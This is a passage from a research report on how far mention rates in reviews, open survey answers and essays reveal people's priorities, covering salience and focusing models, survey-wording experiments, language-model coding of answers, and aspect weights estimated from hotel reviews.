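where a is the level of the attribute and ā is its average. In the shop, the French wine's price is $5 from the average of $15, so its salience is 5/35, or 0.14. The salience of its quality is 0.09. At the restaurant, the price is still $5 from the average, but salience falls to 5/115, or 0.04, and quality now stands out more.

The buyer then multiplies the salient attribute by 2/(1 + δ) and the other by 2δ/(1 + δ), where δ lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller value means a stronger distortion. If δ is 0.5, the multipliers are 1.33 and 0.67. If the better taste is really worth $12 to him and adds $10 to the price, then in the shop, where price is salient, he feels a gain of $8 in taste and a loss of $13.30 in price. At the restaurant, where taste is salient, he feels a gain of $16 and a loss of $6.70.

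He would presumably explain the first choice by the price and the second by the taste. Both comments would accurately report the weights he used, but an analyst who knew nothing about the setting would conclude that he had changed his mind about money. If the theory is right, his comments reflect the weights he used at the time, and an analyst would need to know what he was comparing to apply them to another set of options.

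In Kőszegi and Szeidl's (2013) *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice*, a person puts more weight on a dimension the more the options differ in the satisfaction they would give on it. This favours options with one large advantage over options with several small ones. Suppose that hotel A has a pool worth 3 units of satisfaction to the guest, and hotel B is better by 1 unit each on the bed, the shower, the staff and the breakfast. B is better overall by 4 to 3. But if she weights each dimension by the size of the difference, the pool counts for 3 × 3 = 9 and the four small advantages for 1 each, or 4 in total, so she books A and would probably talk about the pool if asked why.

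Kőszegi and Szeidl assume that focus distorts the choice but not the later experience. They cite a study in which first-year students predicted how happy they would be in different dormitories. The predictions depended heavily on features that varied a lot between buildings, such as location, and not on features that varied little, such as social life. The happiness of older students who had lived in the dormitories did not follow that pattern. The study didn't measure comments, but it suggests that the timing of a comment matters. If the guest comments while comparing hotels, she may exaggerate the dimensions on which they differ most. Her comments after a week in one of them may be closer to what affected her.

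Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019), in *A Model of Relative Thinking*, predict the opposite effect, that a wider range on a dimension reduces the weight of any fixed difference on it. A salary difference of $5,000 seems large among jobs that pay between $108,000 and $113,000 and small among jobs that pay between $68,000 and $153,000. The difference between the top and bottom of the range still counts for more when the range is wider. The limiting case is a car buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 whether the prices differ by $200 or by $20,000, so that each dollar counts a hundred times less in the second market. The people in earlier studies who barely adjusted their stated weights to the range were close to this case.

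To test the prediction, Bushong and colleagues asked 492 people to imagine buying a phone for $500 and being offered $5 off for filling in a 15-minute survey. Some had expected a price between $490 and $510 and a visit of 5 to 55 minutes. Others had expected a price between $190 and $810 and a visit of 15 to 45 minutes. In the first group, 58 percent said they would fill in the survey, compared with 44 percent in the second, for whom $5 was a tiny part of the price range. A second experiment, in which people did real work for pay, had a result in the same direction.

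*Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* (Somerville, 2022) tested the two theories against each other in a laboratory by varying the prices of better and worse versions of several products. The results favoured relative thinking, because people bought more when a price increase widened the range. *Range Effects in Economic Choice* (Bondi, Csaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average participant in Somerville's study would pay about 17 percent more after a seemingly irrelevant option was added.

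Their own experiment suggests that the number of dimensions determines which effect is stronger. About 1,600 participants ranked four work contracts. Two were the same for everyone, one paying £2.20 for 9 counting tasks and the other £2.70 for 12. The other two widened the range of either pay or effort. When pay and effort were the only dimensions, the range made almost no difference. The easier contract was preferred by 48.1 percent of participants when effort had the wide range and 47.3 percent when pay did. When the contracts also included two other kinds of task, the figures were 43.4 and 30.5 percent, a gap of 12.9 points in the direction that focusing predicts. With only two dimensions, a gap of 9.5 points in the same direction appeared when participants could earn a bonus for deciding within 30 seconds.

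Bushong and colleagues suggest that a wide range first draws attention to a dimension and then makes each difference within it look small, an effect called relative thinking. In their account, people attend to both dimensions when there are only two, so only relative thinking matters, but with many dimensions the competition for attention can have the larger effect. The explanation is attractive, but Bondi and colleagues found no relative thinking even with two dimensions, in an experiment modelled on the one that had found it.

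Hotels have many dimensions, so focusing seems more likely to apply when a guest is choosing one. We can only guess whether it also applies to reviews, because the participants compared contracts side by side, while a reviewer describes one stay from memory. If both effects operate, comments and weights could move in opposite directions. Adding one very loud hotel to the list might make guests talk more about noise but give each decibel less weight when choosing among the others. An analyst who sees more comments about noise then can't tell from the comments alone whether the weight per decibel has risen or fallen.

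### Requirements that people notice only when they fail

For some dimensions only bad surprises seem to matter, although so far a deviation has counted equally whether the hotel was better or worse than expected. Kano, Seraku and colleagues (1984), in *Attractive Quality and Must-Be Quality*, argued that quality needs a two-dimensional description because a product's performance and the customer's satisfaction need not rise together. Berger, Blauth and colleagues (1993), in *Kano's Methods for Understanding Customer-defined Quality*, illustrate the resulting categories with cars. Fuel economy is "one-dimensional" because satisfaction rises as it gets better and falls as it gets worse. Brakes are a "must-be" requirement. Poor brakes make the driver dissatisfied, but even excellent brakes leave her neutral. A radio aerial that retracts by itself was, in 1993, an "attractive" feature, which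 pleased drivers who had it and did not bother those who lacked it.

Researchers sort dimensions into these categories with pairs of questions, such as how a customer would feel if the brakes were good and how she would feel if they were poor. The five answers to each question run from "I like it that way" to "I dislike it that way". If she likes good brakes and dislikes poor ones, brake quality is one-dimensional for her. If she says good brakes "must be that way" and dislikes poor ones, it is a basic requirement. Comments in reviews resemble answers to only one question of the pair, because each guest experienced the feature either working or broken.

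In the mention formula, a basic requirement has a deviation of 0 unless it falls short. The guest in the earlier example had a 5 percent chance of mentioning fire safety. If she finds an alarm hanging from its wires, a deviation of 0.3, the first term rises from 0 to 20 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 3, the logit rises from −3 to 0, and the chance of a mention rises to 50 percent. If the fault is also easy to see and describe, the cost term falls from 4 to 2 and the chance rises to 88 percent. Her weight on fire safety is 0.5 in all three cases.

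How often reviewers mention a basic requirement depends mostly on how often it fails. If one hotel stay in fifty involves a broken alarm and half of the guests who find one write about it, fire safety still appears in fewer than 6 percent of all reviews. The share of affected guests who mention the fault is much better evidence of what they care about, but calculating it requires a record of faults from a source other than the reviews. An attractive extra has the reverse problem. Guests who got a free upgrade may mention it often, but those who didn't get one have no occasion to say whether they would have cared.

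Basic requirements also fit poorly with the additive model behind the weights. Better brakes matter a lot to a driver whose brakes are poor but hardly at all to one whose brakes are good, so a single weight for brakes averages over two very different parts of the scale. *How to delight your customers* describes customers at the poor end of that scale as extremely dissatisfied.

### When the ranking by mentions matches the ranking by weight

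Under the mention formula, dimension i comes up more often than dimension j when

b(wᵢdᵢ − wⱼdⱼ) + g(aᵢ − aⱼ) − (cᵢ − cⱼ) > 0

This ranks dimensions by weight if they all deviated from expectations by the same amount, greater than zero, and comments on them were equally useful and equally easy to make. The ranking also holds without exact equality, as long as the weightier dimension deviated at least as much and was at least as useful and as easy to comment on.

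When the other terms favour the dimension with less weight, the one with more weight comes up more often only if the difference in weight is large enough to outweigh them. With equal usefulness and cost, safety at 0.5 comes up more often than friendliness at 0.2 as long as its deviation is more than 0.4 times as large. A difference in cost is harder to offset. In the earlier example, fire safety has 0.3 more weight than breakfast, but its cost is 2 higher. If both deviated equally, fire safety would come up more often only if that deviation exceeded a third of the whole scale. The evidence on ease of judgement bears on how large such differences in cost are in practice.

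The guest must also have noticed both dimensions, since she can't comment on something she didn't notice, however much weight she gives it. Under Gabaix's rule, attention to a dimension depends on its weight multiplied by how much it varies, so the safest comparison is between dimensions that vary about equally from hotel to hotel. If the options she saw changed her weights, a correct ranking describes that choice and may not hold for the next one.

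When many guests are pooled, mention rates can also rank dimensions differently from average weights, because a mention rate counts people and a weight measures how much each of them cares. Suppose every guest gives quiet a weight of 0.3, while the 30 percent who drive give parking 0.7 and the rest give it 0.15. The average weight for parking is then 0.315, slightly more than for quiet. But if both dimensions have the deviation, usefulness and cost that quiet had in the table, 80 percent of guests mention quiet and only 68 percent mention parking. Nearly all the drivers already mention parking, so the strength of their feeling can't raise the mention rate any further.

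## What people name when asked an open question

A hotel that wants to know what its guests care about can ask them, "What matters most to you in a hotel?" Each guest answers in her own words, and an analyst counts how many name breakfast, quiet and so on. This avoids some of the problems with reviews, because everyone gets the same question and a guest can answer even if nothing surprised her. But she still has to think of the dimension, put it into words and guess what sort of answer the hotel wants.

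### Turning answers into counts

The analyst first reads a sample of the answers and writes a list of categories, with a rule for what belongs in each. Two coders then sort all the answers independently, and she checks how often they agree. For rare categories, raw agreement looks better than it is. If each coder put 10 percent of the answers under "breakfast" at random, they would still agree about 82 percent of them (0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

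κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who agree on 91 percent of the answers can have a kappa of only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

The result also depends on what she divides by. Suppose 100 guests name 250 things in total, and 50 guests name breakfast. Breakfast then has a mention rate of 50 percent but makes up only 20 percent of all mentions. If the other guests had listed more things, the second figure would fall even though as many guests had named breakfast. The share of guests is therefore the safer measure.

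Many researchers count only the first thing each person names. Others score each item by its position. On a list of four, the first item might score 1, the second 0.75, the third 0.5 and the last 0.25, while anything not named scores 0. The researcher then averages each item's scores over all respondents. Both methods assume that people name things in the order they come to mind, and that what matters more comes to mind sooner. The second assumption is doubtful, because a guest who slept badly last night may think of quiet first even if she usually cares more about price.

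*Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data* (Haaland, Roth and colleagues, 2025) reviews how economists use answers to open questions and distinguishes two purposes. Researchers who want to know why people did something need their full explanations, but those who want to know what people are paying attention to can usually just record which topics they raise. Open questions suit the second purpose because they have no answer options to draw attention to a topic.

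The same review describes researchers who reorder their survey questions to make people think about a particular issue, then ask an open question to check whether it worked. If this works, answers to an open question partly reflect the questions that came before it. A hotel that asks ten questions about cleanliness just before the open one will probably get a high mention rate for cleanliness.

### Coding with language models

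Singer and Couper (2017) write in *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments* that open questions became rare in large surveys mainly because of their cost. Language models have made it much cheaper to sort the answers into categories. *Everything You Need to Know About CS Education* (2025) reports a survey of more than 18,000 people in which OpenAI's GPT-4o translated the open answers into English and proposed topics for each question. Two of the researchers then checked the answers under each topic and added topics of their own.

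*AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) compared several models on a harder task, sorting the reasons Germans gave for taking part in surveys. Only a model with extra training on hand-coded answers performed satisfactorily. The other models recognised some reasons better than others, which changed how common each reason appeared. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but uneven errors are a particular problem when ranking dimensions.

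Suppose that 30 percent of guests name quiet and 30 percent name the staff. A model recognises 90 percent of the answers about quiet but only 60 percent of those about staff, which can be vaguer ("they made us feel at home"). It also wrongly assigns 2 percent of the remaining answers to each category. The measured rates are then 28.4 percent for quiet and 19.4 percent for staff, and quiet seems to matter much more. An analyst who has coded a random sample by hand can estimate the model's errors and undo them:

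true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false alarm rate)

For the staff this gives (0.194 − 0.02) ÷ (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.30, which is correct.

Language models can also conduct the interview. Haaland and colleagues note that an AI interviewer can ask for clarification and follow up on an answer, which a text box can't do. A guest who types "quiet" and stops may have had more to say, and answering a follow-up question takes less effort than writing a full answer at the start.

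### Evidence that the answers reflect concerns

Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, found that almost everyone answered the open questions in American election surveys. The few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer open questions in general. This is evidence against the old objection that open questions measure how articulate people are. If the same holds for hotels, a blank answer is weak evidence that a guest has no strong concerns.

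Geer (1991) then ran an experiment, reported in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, on whether people use their answers to name the issues that are important to them, and concluded that on balance they do. This is the most direct support for inferring priorities from what people name, but it supports only a fairly modest version of that inference. People's answers can reflect their important concerns without including all of them, and the most common answer isn't necessarily the one people give the most weight.

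In *Open-ended survey questions elicit people's first-order concerns*, Ferrario and Stantcheva asked Americans for their main considerations about income and estate taxes. They hold that such answers capture both what matters to people and what is at the top of their minds, which this report calls relevance and salience. The two often go together, since people presumably think more about what they care about. But a taxpayer who has just filed her return may think first of the paperwork even if she cares far more about fairness.

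People may also make up their reasons afterwards. Haaland and colleagues warn of this, citing a long line of critics who argue that explanations of behaviour often reflect what sounds reasonable. They also cite contrary evidence from Morris and colleagues, whose participants chose between homes and, straight afterwards, reported quite accurately how much weight they had given each feature. An open question about hotels in general is further from any actual choice, so a guest can more easily give the answer a sensible traveller would.

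### Answers that change when people see a list

The main evidence against reading mention rates as priorities comes from experiments in which some people get an open question and others get the same question with a list of answers. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who ran many of these experiments, asked Americans what was most important for children to learn to prepare for life. When "to think for themselves" was on a list, 61.5 percent chose it. Without a list, 4.6 percent gave an answer that fit that category.

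Many people may therefore agree that something is important even when few mention it. Some parents may have thought independence too obvious to mention. Others may have given a more concrete answer, such as a good education, and recognised the broader one only when they saw it. But a list can also mislead by leaving out answers that people would have given. In another of their experiments, described in Bit by Bit's *Wiki surveys*, people said what they would most prefer in a job. The list offered high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Nearly 60 percent of the answers to the open version fell outside all five categories.

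Election surveys show the same pattern. In an experiment after the 2008 presidential election, the Pew Research Center (2025) asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. Of those given a list of five issues, 58 percent chose the economy, compared with 35 percent of those who answered in their own words. Among voters who used their own words, 43 percent named something that was not on the list. Only 8 percent of those given the list did so, though they could also give other answers. Four years earlier, "moral values" had come first in the national exit poll, which used a list. Mystery Pollster (2004), a blog about polling, reported a follow-up by Pew in which 27 percent chose moral values from the same list, while about 14 percent named them unprompted.

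Schuman and Jacqueline Scott took this further in a 1987 article in *Science*. They asked one group an open question about the most important problem facing the country. They gave the other group a list of four problems that people rarely volunteered: the quality of public schools, pollution, legalised abortion and the energy shortage. This group could also name a different problem. About 2 percent of the first group named any of the four, compared with 60 percent of the second. Public schools, which almost nobody named in the open version, came first in the list version with 32 percent.

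The answers people chose from the list aren't a reliable guide to their true priorities. Schuman and Scott picked the four problems because people rarely gave them as answers, and people who see a list tend to choose from it even when they are allowed to answer something else. The open question is biased towards whatever people can think of in a few seconds. In a hotel survey, an open question would understate how much guests care about fire safety, because few would mention it, while a list would overstate it, because many might tick it.

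Schuman and Scott concluded that researchers should stop hoping to use a question, or even a set of questions, "to assess preferences in an absolute sense". Moore (2011), in *Three Schools of Thought on “Public Opinion” Measures*, called this view nihilism and argued that polls can measure opinion in absolute terms if they also measure how strongly people feel and whether they have an opinion at all. Schuman (2012), in *Comment on David Moore’s “What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us”*, rejected the label. He said he took polls, including single questions, seriously but objected to reporting percentages as if they were referendum results. In the exchange with Moore, he put more trust in differences between groups and changes over time.

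His position fits the mention formula, in which whatever two groups share cancels out when an analyst compares them on one dimension. If both groups answer the same question, most of the effect of its wording should cancel out too. Comparisons over time are less reliable. Moore mentions a critique by George Bishop and Stephen Mockabee that people may understand the same question differently from one year to the next.

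### The most important problem

The question that Schuman and Scott used dates from the 1930s, when the pollster George Gallup developed it, and it has appeared in more than 450 American surveys since 1950. The standard version is "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Journalists and politicians use the answers as a measure of public priorities. In September 2009, only 1 percent of respondents to a CBS News and *New York Times* poll named the environment, which suggests that Americans hardly cared about it.

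Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, suspected that the wording of the standard question makes people less likely to name global warming. The question asks about one country and the present, whereas global warming affects the whole world and most of its harm will come later. They randomly assigned each of 906 American adults to one of four open questions and counted the first problem each person named.

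| Most important problem facing … | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or environment | Terrorism | Health care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the country today | 49% | 1% | 2% | 11% |
| the world today | 32% | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| the world in the future | 21% | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| the world in the future if nothing is done to stop it (most "serious" problem) | 10% | 25% | 10% | 5% |

The economy fell from 49 to 10 percent, and the environment rose from 1 to 25 percent to become the most common answer. A telephone survey of 1,005 people found nearly the same shift between the first and last wordings. The economy fell from 54 to 16 percent, and the environment rose from 2 to 21 percent.

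Different weights can't explain this, because the researchers assigned the questions at random, so the four groups cared about the economy and the environment equally on average, apart from small differences due to chance. A person can also give different answers without changing her mind. She may believe that unemployment is doing the most harm in her country this year and that global warming will do the most harm to the world over the next century. She would then honestly answer "unemployment" to the first question and "global warming" to the last.

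A third experiment, with 3,486 people and 12 wordings, separated the effects of the phrases. Changing "the country" to "the world" reduced mentions of the economy by 17 percentage points and increased mentions of the environment by 10. Changing "today" to "the future" moved them in the same directions by 14 and 6 points, and adding "if nothing is done to stop it" did so by 7 and 2. Replacing "important" with "serious" made no significant difference. Only 2.1 percent of the people invited took part, so the sample was not representative, but that matters less when comparing randomly assigned groups.

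Each phrase seemed to have the same effect on the odds of naming a problem whatever the rest of the question said. For the economy, the four changes multiplied the odds by 0.42, 0.51, 0.68 and 0.89, or by about 0.13 together. With the standard wording, 51 percent named the economy, so the odds were 0.51/0.49, or 1.04. Multiplying by 0.13 gives odds of about 0.135, which means about 12 percent would name the economy, close to the 13 percent who did when the question contained all four changes. An analyst could in principle use such estimates to predict how rewording would affect a mention rate, but only for questions much like these.

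Yeager and colleagues added the phrase "if nothing is done to stop it" because they thought some people would leave out a serious problem that they expected society to solve. A hotel guest may leave out fire safety for the same reason. If the hotel instead asked what would be most serious for it to neglect, she might well name fire safety first, with the same weights as before.

Events also affect what people name. In the CBS News and *New York Times* polls, the economy and unemployment rose from 24 percent of answers in January 2008 to 61 percent a year later, during the financial crisis, and were at 48 percent in December 2009. People may have come to care more about jobs in that year. But the economy had also become much worse than usual and was heavily covered in the news, so the share could have risen even if people gave the same weight as before to a given rise in unemployment. Asking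 an open question about "today" doesn't remove this problem of deviation. Frankovic, who directed surveys at CBS News, described a similar period during the war in Iraq, when 31 percent of respondents to one poll named the war and no other issue had reached 10 percent for months.

The ranking can also depend on how coders group the answers. When the question was about the world in the future, 21 percent named the economy, 14 percent the environment and 7 percent energy. A researcher who counted energy as part of the environment would report a tie for first place. A hotel analyst makes the same kind of choice when deciding whether "friendly", "helpful" and "quick check-in" are three dimensions or one, service.

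In the telephone survey, answers to the same question may have differed with people's priorities. The interviewers also asked how much effort the federal government should put into serious future problems. Among people who wanted a lot or a great deal, 24 percent had named the environment in the future version of the question, compared with 11 percent of the rest. The effort question didn't mention the environment, so this is only an indirect check. Yeager and colleagues recommend asking both the standard and future versions, and do not think the standard one is flawed.

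### Essays about values

Psychologists think of values such as honesty or security as fairly stable, so they should be easier to measure than the problems facing a country, which come and go. Researchers usually measure values with the Schwartz Value Survey. Respondents rate 57 items from −1 to 7 by how important each is as a guiding principle in their lives. Researchers combine the ratings into ten values, such as tradition, power and benevolence, then subtract each person's average rating because some people rate everything highly.

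Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Values in Words*, compared this questionnaire with what people write when nobody gives them a list. They asked 767 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives. The same people filled in the questionnaire and wrote a second essay about everything they had done in the past week. A program looked for words that tended to occur together and found 16 themes in the values essays and 27 in the behaviour essays. A person's score on a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it.

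What people wrote about in their essays only weakly matched their questionnaire scores. People who wrote about religion tended to score higher on tradition, and those who wrote about honesty scored slightly higher on benevolence. But eight of the 16 themes, including work, had no correlation as large as 0.1 with any of the ten values. Even the stronger correlations were low for two measures that are supposed to capture the same thing.

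The essays predicted the behaviour people reported better than the questionnaire did. Of the 27 behaviour themes, 14 had a correlation of 0.1 or more with at least one essay theme, while only 6 correlated that strongly with any questionnaire score. Boyd and colleagues conclude that simply asking people what is important to them is more informative than a standard questionnaire.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The essays yielded 16 themes and the questionnaire measured ten values, so the essays had 432 chances to correlate with a behaviour and the questionnaire had 270. Luck would produce only two or three correlations of that size in either set, so the essays' extra chances explain only part of the difference. A correlation of 0.1 also means one measure explains just 1 percent of the variation in the other.

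More importantly, the values and behaviour essays were the same kind of task in the same survey, and the program scored both by counting words. A mother is likely to write about her children in both essays. That would link the value theme of family to the behaviour theme of family care even if she cared no more about her family than a childless person does about his parents and friends. Nobody observed what the participants did. The researchers mention that a closed questionnaire about recent behaviour agreed strongly with the behaviour essays. This is reassuring about the essays' accuracy, but the questionnaire was also a self-report.

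Counting words is also a rough way to measure how much someone cares. Boyd and colleagues print one participant's full essay, which has 84 words, so each matching word adds 1.19 percentage points to a score. The participant used "honest" once and so scored 1.19 for honesty, above the sample average of 0.86. The score for work is 4.76, more than four times the average, and comes from four words. These appear to be "work", "hard" and two uses of "best", a word the program had assigned to the work theme. One "best" is in the phrase "hoping for the best".

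The researchers present this essay as evidence that the questionnaire misses things, because the participant's ten value scores show no particularly strong values. Yet the score for power was 1.72 points below the participant's own average, a fairly clear result. People rarely list what they don't care about in an essay about their values. A questionnaire can show that someone cares little about power, but if an essay doesn't mention power, the writer may not have thought of it.

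In a second study, Boyd and colleagues applied the themes to the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users, of whom 1,260 had completed the questionnaire. The value themes again predicted a wider range of what users wrote about than the questionnaire did. This time the researchers removed words that appeared in both the value and the behaviour themes. But both scores came from the same posts, so a person's style and circumstances could still have influenced both.

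In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues started from Schwartz's theory instead of the texts. They compiled more than 1,000 words that refer to his ten values and counted them in social media posts, essays and books by over 180,000 people. For seven of the values, the counts correlated with questionnaire scores at between 0.1 and 0.4, so how often people referred to a value explained at most about 16 percent of the variation in how important they said it was. Boyd's themes predicted other texts better, which the researchers expected because the program had derived those themes from the texts, but they argue that such themes are hard to apply elsewhere. They also cite an earlier study of 799 Reddit users, in which no single category of words correlated with a value score at more than 0.18, although all the categories together explained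 14 to 18 percent of the variation.

Correlations of this size can help an analyst with a large sample find out, for example, whether references to tradition are more common in one region than another, but they are too weak for inferring a particular writer's priorities. Ponizovskiy and colleagues note that most people regard all ten values as desirable. If so, what someone chooses to write about may depend less on which values she holds than on which of them are currently causing her trouble, and this could explain the low correlations even if the measurement is good.

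### Motives in invented stories

Some psychologists study people's motives through the stories they make up, rather than by asking them about themselves. In a picture story exercise, participants look at ambiguous pictures, such as two people in a laboratory, and make up a story about each. Trained coders then count the references to a motive. A character who wants to do a job better than anyone else, for example, counts towards achievement. Participants are free to dwell on whatever they like, so this measure is also based on what people choose to bring up.

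In 2014, Köllner and Schultheiss combined many such studies to compare the story scores with questionnaires about the same motives. The average correlations for achievement, affiliation and power were all below 0.15. Unreliable scores can't explain correlations that low, because even if the stories had a reliability of 0.6 and the questionnaires 0.8, two measures of the same motive could still correlate at up to 0.69.

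Researchers following David McClelland believe that the two methods measure different things. They think stories reflect motives that people aren't fully aware of and that influence their spontaneous behavior over long periods, while questionnaires reflect goals people consciously endorse and better predict deliberate choices. If they are right, the low correlations don't show that either method is wrong. But for these motives, an analyst would usually be mistaken to substitute the recurring themes in someone's writing for her stated weights. A direct answer to "What matters most to you?" is probably closer to the questionnaire, since the respondent knows she is describing her own priorities.

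### Naming areas of life and then weighting them

Most of the studies above compare what people name with their answers to a separate questionnaire that uses its own categories, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in labels. A method from medicine avoids this by having each person weight the things they have just named. Researchers at the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland developed this method, the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life (SEIQoL), in the early 1990s. They objected to standard questionnaires that measure every patient's quality of life by the same things, such as being able to climb stairs.

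An interviewer asks the patient to name the five areas of life that are most important to her quality of life. If she can't think of five, the interviewer may read out some examples. She then rates how well each area is going, from worst possible to best possible. In the original version, she next looks at about 30 imaginary people whose lives are going well in some of her five areas and badly in others, and rates the overall quality of each life. A regression on these ratings gives her derived weights. In a shorter version, she instead adjusts five coloured segments of a disc until the size of each matches the importance of its area. These sizes are her stated weights. In both versions, the additive formula gives an overall score.

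An invented patient shows how naming and weighting can differ.

| Area, in the order she names them | Weight | How well it is going (0–100) | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.20 | 40 | 8.0 |
| Family | 0.35 | 80 | 28.0 |
| Work | 0.10 | 50 | 5.0 |
| Friends | 0.25 | 70 | 17.5 |
| Garden | 0.10 | 90 | 9.0 |
| Quality of life | | | 67.5 |

She names health first, perhaps because it is going badly or because she is talking to someone in a hospital, but gives more weight to family and friends. An analyst with only her list would have ranked health highest. With enough patients, a researcher could measure how well the order of naming predicts the weights, and test whether people tend to name an area earlier when it is going badly. The original version is particularly suitable for this because the imaginary lives give every area the same range, from worst to best, so the weights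 don't depend on how the patient's own life is going.

Each patient names exactly five areas, whether she has two strong concerns or ten. She never weights the areas she leaves out, so the method can't show whether they matter less to her. A researcher could find out by also asking her to weight several areas that other patients named. If patients often gave these as much weight as their own five, leaving out an area would be poor evidence that a patient didn't care about it.

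## Reviews, optional ratings and search filters

Guests choose whether to write a review, and those who do describe a particular stay without being asked what matters to them. Analysts like reviews anyway because they are plentiful and nearly free, and most include an overall star rating. Analysts can use these ratings instead of counting how often guests mention each topic. If guests who complain about noise give far fewer stars than guests who complain about breakfast, noise probably affects their judgement more, regardless of how often each is mentioned.

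### Estimating weights from text and stars

Wang, Lu and Zhai (2010), in *Latent Aspect Rating Analysis on Review Text Data*, used this idea to estimate the weights behind each review. First, a program splits the text by dimension. The analyst supplies a few seed words for each dimension, such as "suite", "view" and "bed" for the room, and the program assigns each sentence to the dimension whose words appear in it most often. It then finds other words that are unusually common in those sentences, adds them to the list and sorts the sentences again. The choice of seed words limits which weights the method can estimate. Wang and colleagues used "breakfast" as a seed word for service, so their method can't give breakfast a separate weight.

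Next, the program scores each dimension from the words the guest used about it. It learns a positive or negative value for each word from the reviews. For example, "ok" was negative for rooms, although a standard sentiment dictionary lists it as positive. The score depends on each word's share of the text about that dimension, so ten sentences about the room don't automatically count for more than one.

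The method then treats the overall rating as a weighted sum of these scores:

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ + error

Here r is the number of stars, sᵢ is the score for dimension i and wᵢ is its weight. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. This is the additive formula again, except that the scores come from the text.

The last step is to estimate the weights for each review, which is difficult because one review supplies only one equation for seven unknown weights. Wang and colleagues assume that reviewers' weights vary around a common average. For each review, the program finds weights that predict the stars well and stay fairly close to that average. It then updates the average and the word values, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize.

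### Scores tested directly, weights indirectly

Wang and colleagues collected 235,793 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor in early 2009. Guests could also give stars for seven dimensions, including value, location and cleanliness, so the researchers could compare the program's scores with the guests' own ratings. But only 780 reviews had text on all seven. When a review doesn't mention a dimension, the formula gives that dimension a score of 0, which is lower than the worst star rating, whatever the guest thought of it. The researchers therefore merged all the reviews of each hotel into one, which left 1,850. This filled the gaps, but weights estimated from a merged review describe a hotel's guests as a group, and the method was meant to find the weights of individuals.

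*Beyond a Single Story* (2026) reports similar gaps. Of six dimensions in its TripAdvisor data, three appeared in fewer than half of the reviews. Combining reviews from as few as ten similar users raised coverage above 80 percent. Pooling raises coverage even when interest is low. If each of ten guests has a 15 percent chance of mentioning a dimension, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 percent. High coverage therefore doesn't show that any particular guest cares about the dimension.

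In the merged reviews, the program's scores for the seven dimensions had an average correlation of 0.464 with the guests' own scores. Three simpler methods achieved between 0.136 and 0.294, and a model trained on the guests' dimension scores achieved 0.557. So the program identified moderately well which aspects of a hotel guests liked more. It was less good at ranking hotels on a single dimension, where its correlation was 0.618 and one of the simpler methods achieved 0.783.

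These tests concern the scores. Wang and colleagues could check the weights only indirectly, because TripAdvisor didn't ask guests for them. In one check, they took hotels with five stars for value in four cities and compared the weight on value with the weights on location, room and service. They reasoned that a guest who cares a lot about price will call a hotel good value only if it is cheap. In Amsterdam, the ten hotels with the highest ratio of value weight to location weight cost $191 on average, and the ten with the lowest cost $271. The hotels with the higher ratios were cheaper in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

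In another check, they imagined a traveller who gives value a weight of 0.9. The top five recommended hotels cost $289 on average when they used only the tenth of reviewers whose weights were closest to hers, and $413 when they used all the reviewers. Both results are encouraging, but they could also arise if guests write more warmly about price at cheap hotels, because the method tends to give more weight to whatever a happy guest praises most.

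In *Latent Aspect Rating Analysis without Aspect Keyword Supervision* (2011), the same researchers removed the need for seed words by letting the program find the dimensions itself. One of their examples is a review that covers the small bathrooms, the excellent breakfast, the friendly staff and the nearby restaurants, and mentions the "reasonable price" only in passing. The program gives value the highest weight, 0.41, and location the lowest, 0.11. A dimension's weight can therefore differ greatly from the share of words about it. The high weight for value could be right, but only the guest could confirm that price mattered most.

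### How a dirty room raises the weight of cleanliness

Wang and colleagues also compared the weights at cheap hotels (under $100) and expensive ones (over $800). In each group they took the ten hotels with the best overall ratings and the ten with the worst.

| Dimension | Cheap, 1 star | Cheap, 5 stars | Expensive, 3 stars | Expensive, 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness | 0.294 | 0.116 | 0.163 | 0.081 |
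| Service | 0.049 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.251 |
| Location | 0.082 | 0.161 | 0.074 | 0.171 |
| Room | 0.121 | 0.126 | 0.162 | 0.098 |
| Value | 0.093 | 0.171 | 0.148 | 0.134 |

Among the cheap hotels, cleanliness has a weight of 0.294 at those rated one star and 0.116 at those rated five. This is probably because the worst hotels were dirty and the dirt spoiled the stay. It is unlikely that their guests cared two and a half times as much about cleanliness, since people who cared that much would have tried to avoid dirty hotels. Service at the expensive hotels shows the reverse pattern, with a weight of 0.251 where guests were delighted and 0.101 where they were not. Wang and colleagues reasonably read the table as showing why guests gave high or low ratings, but it would be a mistake to read it as a list of stable priorities.

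The method itself helps to create this pattern. Suppose, more simply than in the original model, that reviewers' weights vary equally and independently around the average, apart from having to add up to 1. As long as no weight hits 0 or 1, the best estimate for one review is then

wᵢ = average wᵢ + k(sᵢ − s̄)(r − r̂)

where s̄ is the mean of the review's dimension scores, r̂ is the number of stars that the average weights predict, and k is a positive number that depends on how closely the model tries to fit the stars. Take three dimensions with average weights of one third each, and a guest whose text implies scores of 1 for cleanliness, 4 for location and 4 for service. The model predicts three stars. If she gives two stars and k is 0.1, her weight for cleanliness rises to 0.53 and the other two fall to 0.23. If she gives four stars, her weight for cleanliness falls to 0.13 and the others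 rise to 0.43.

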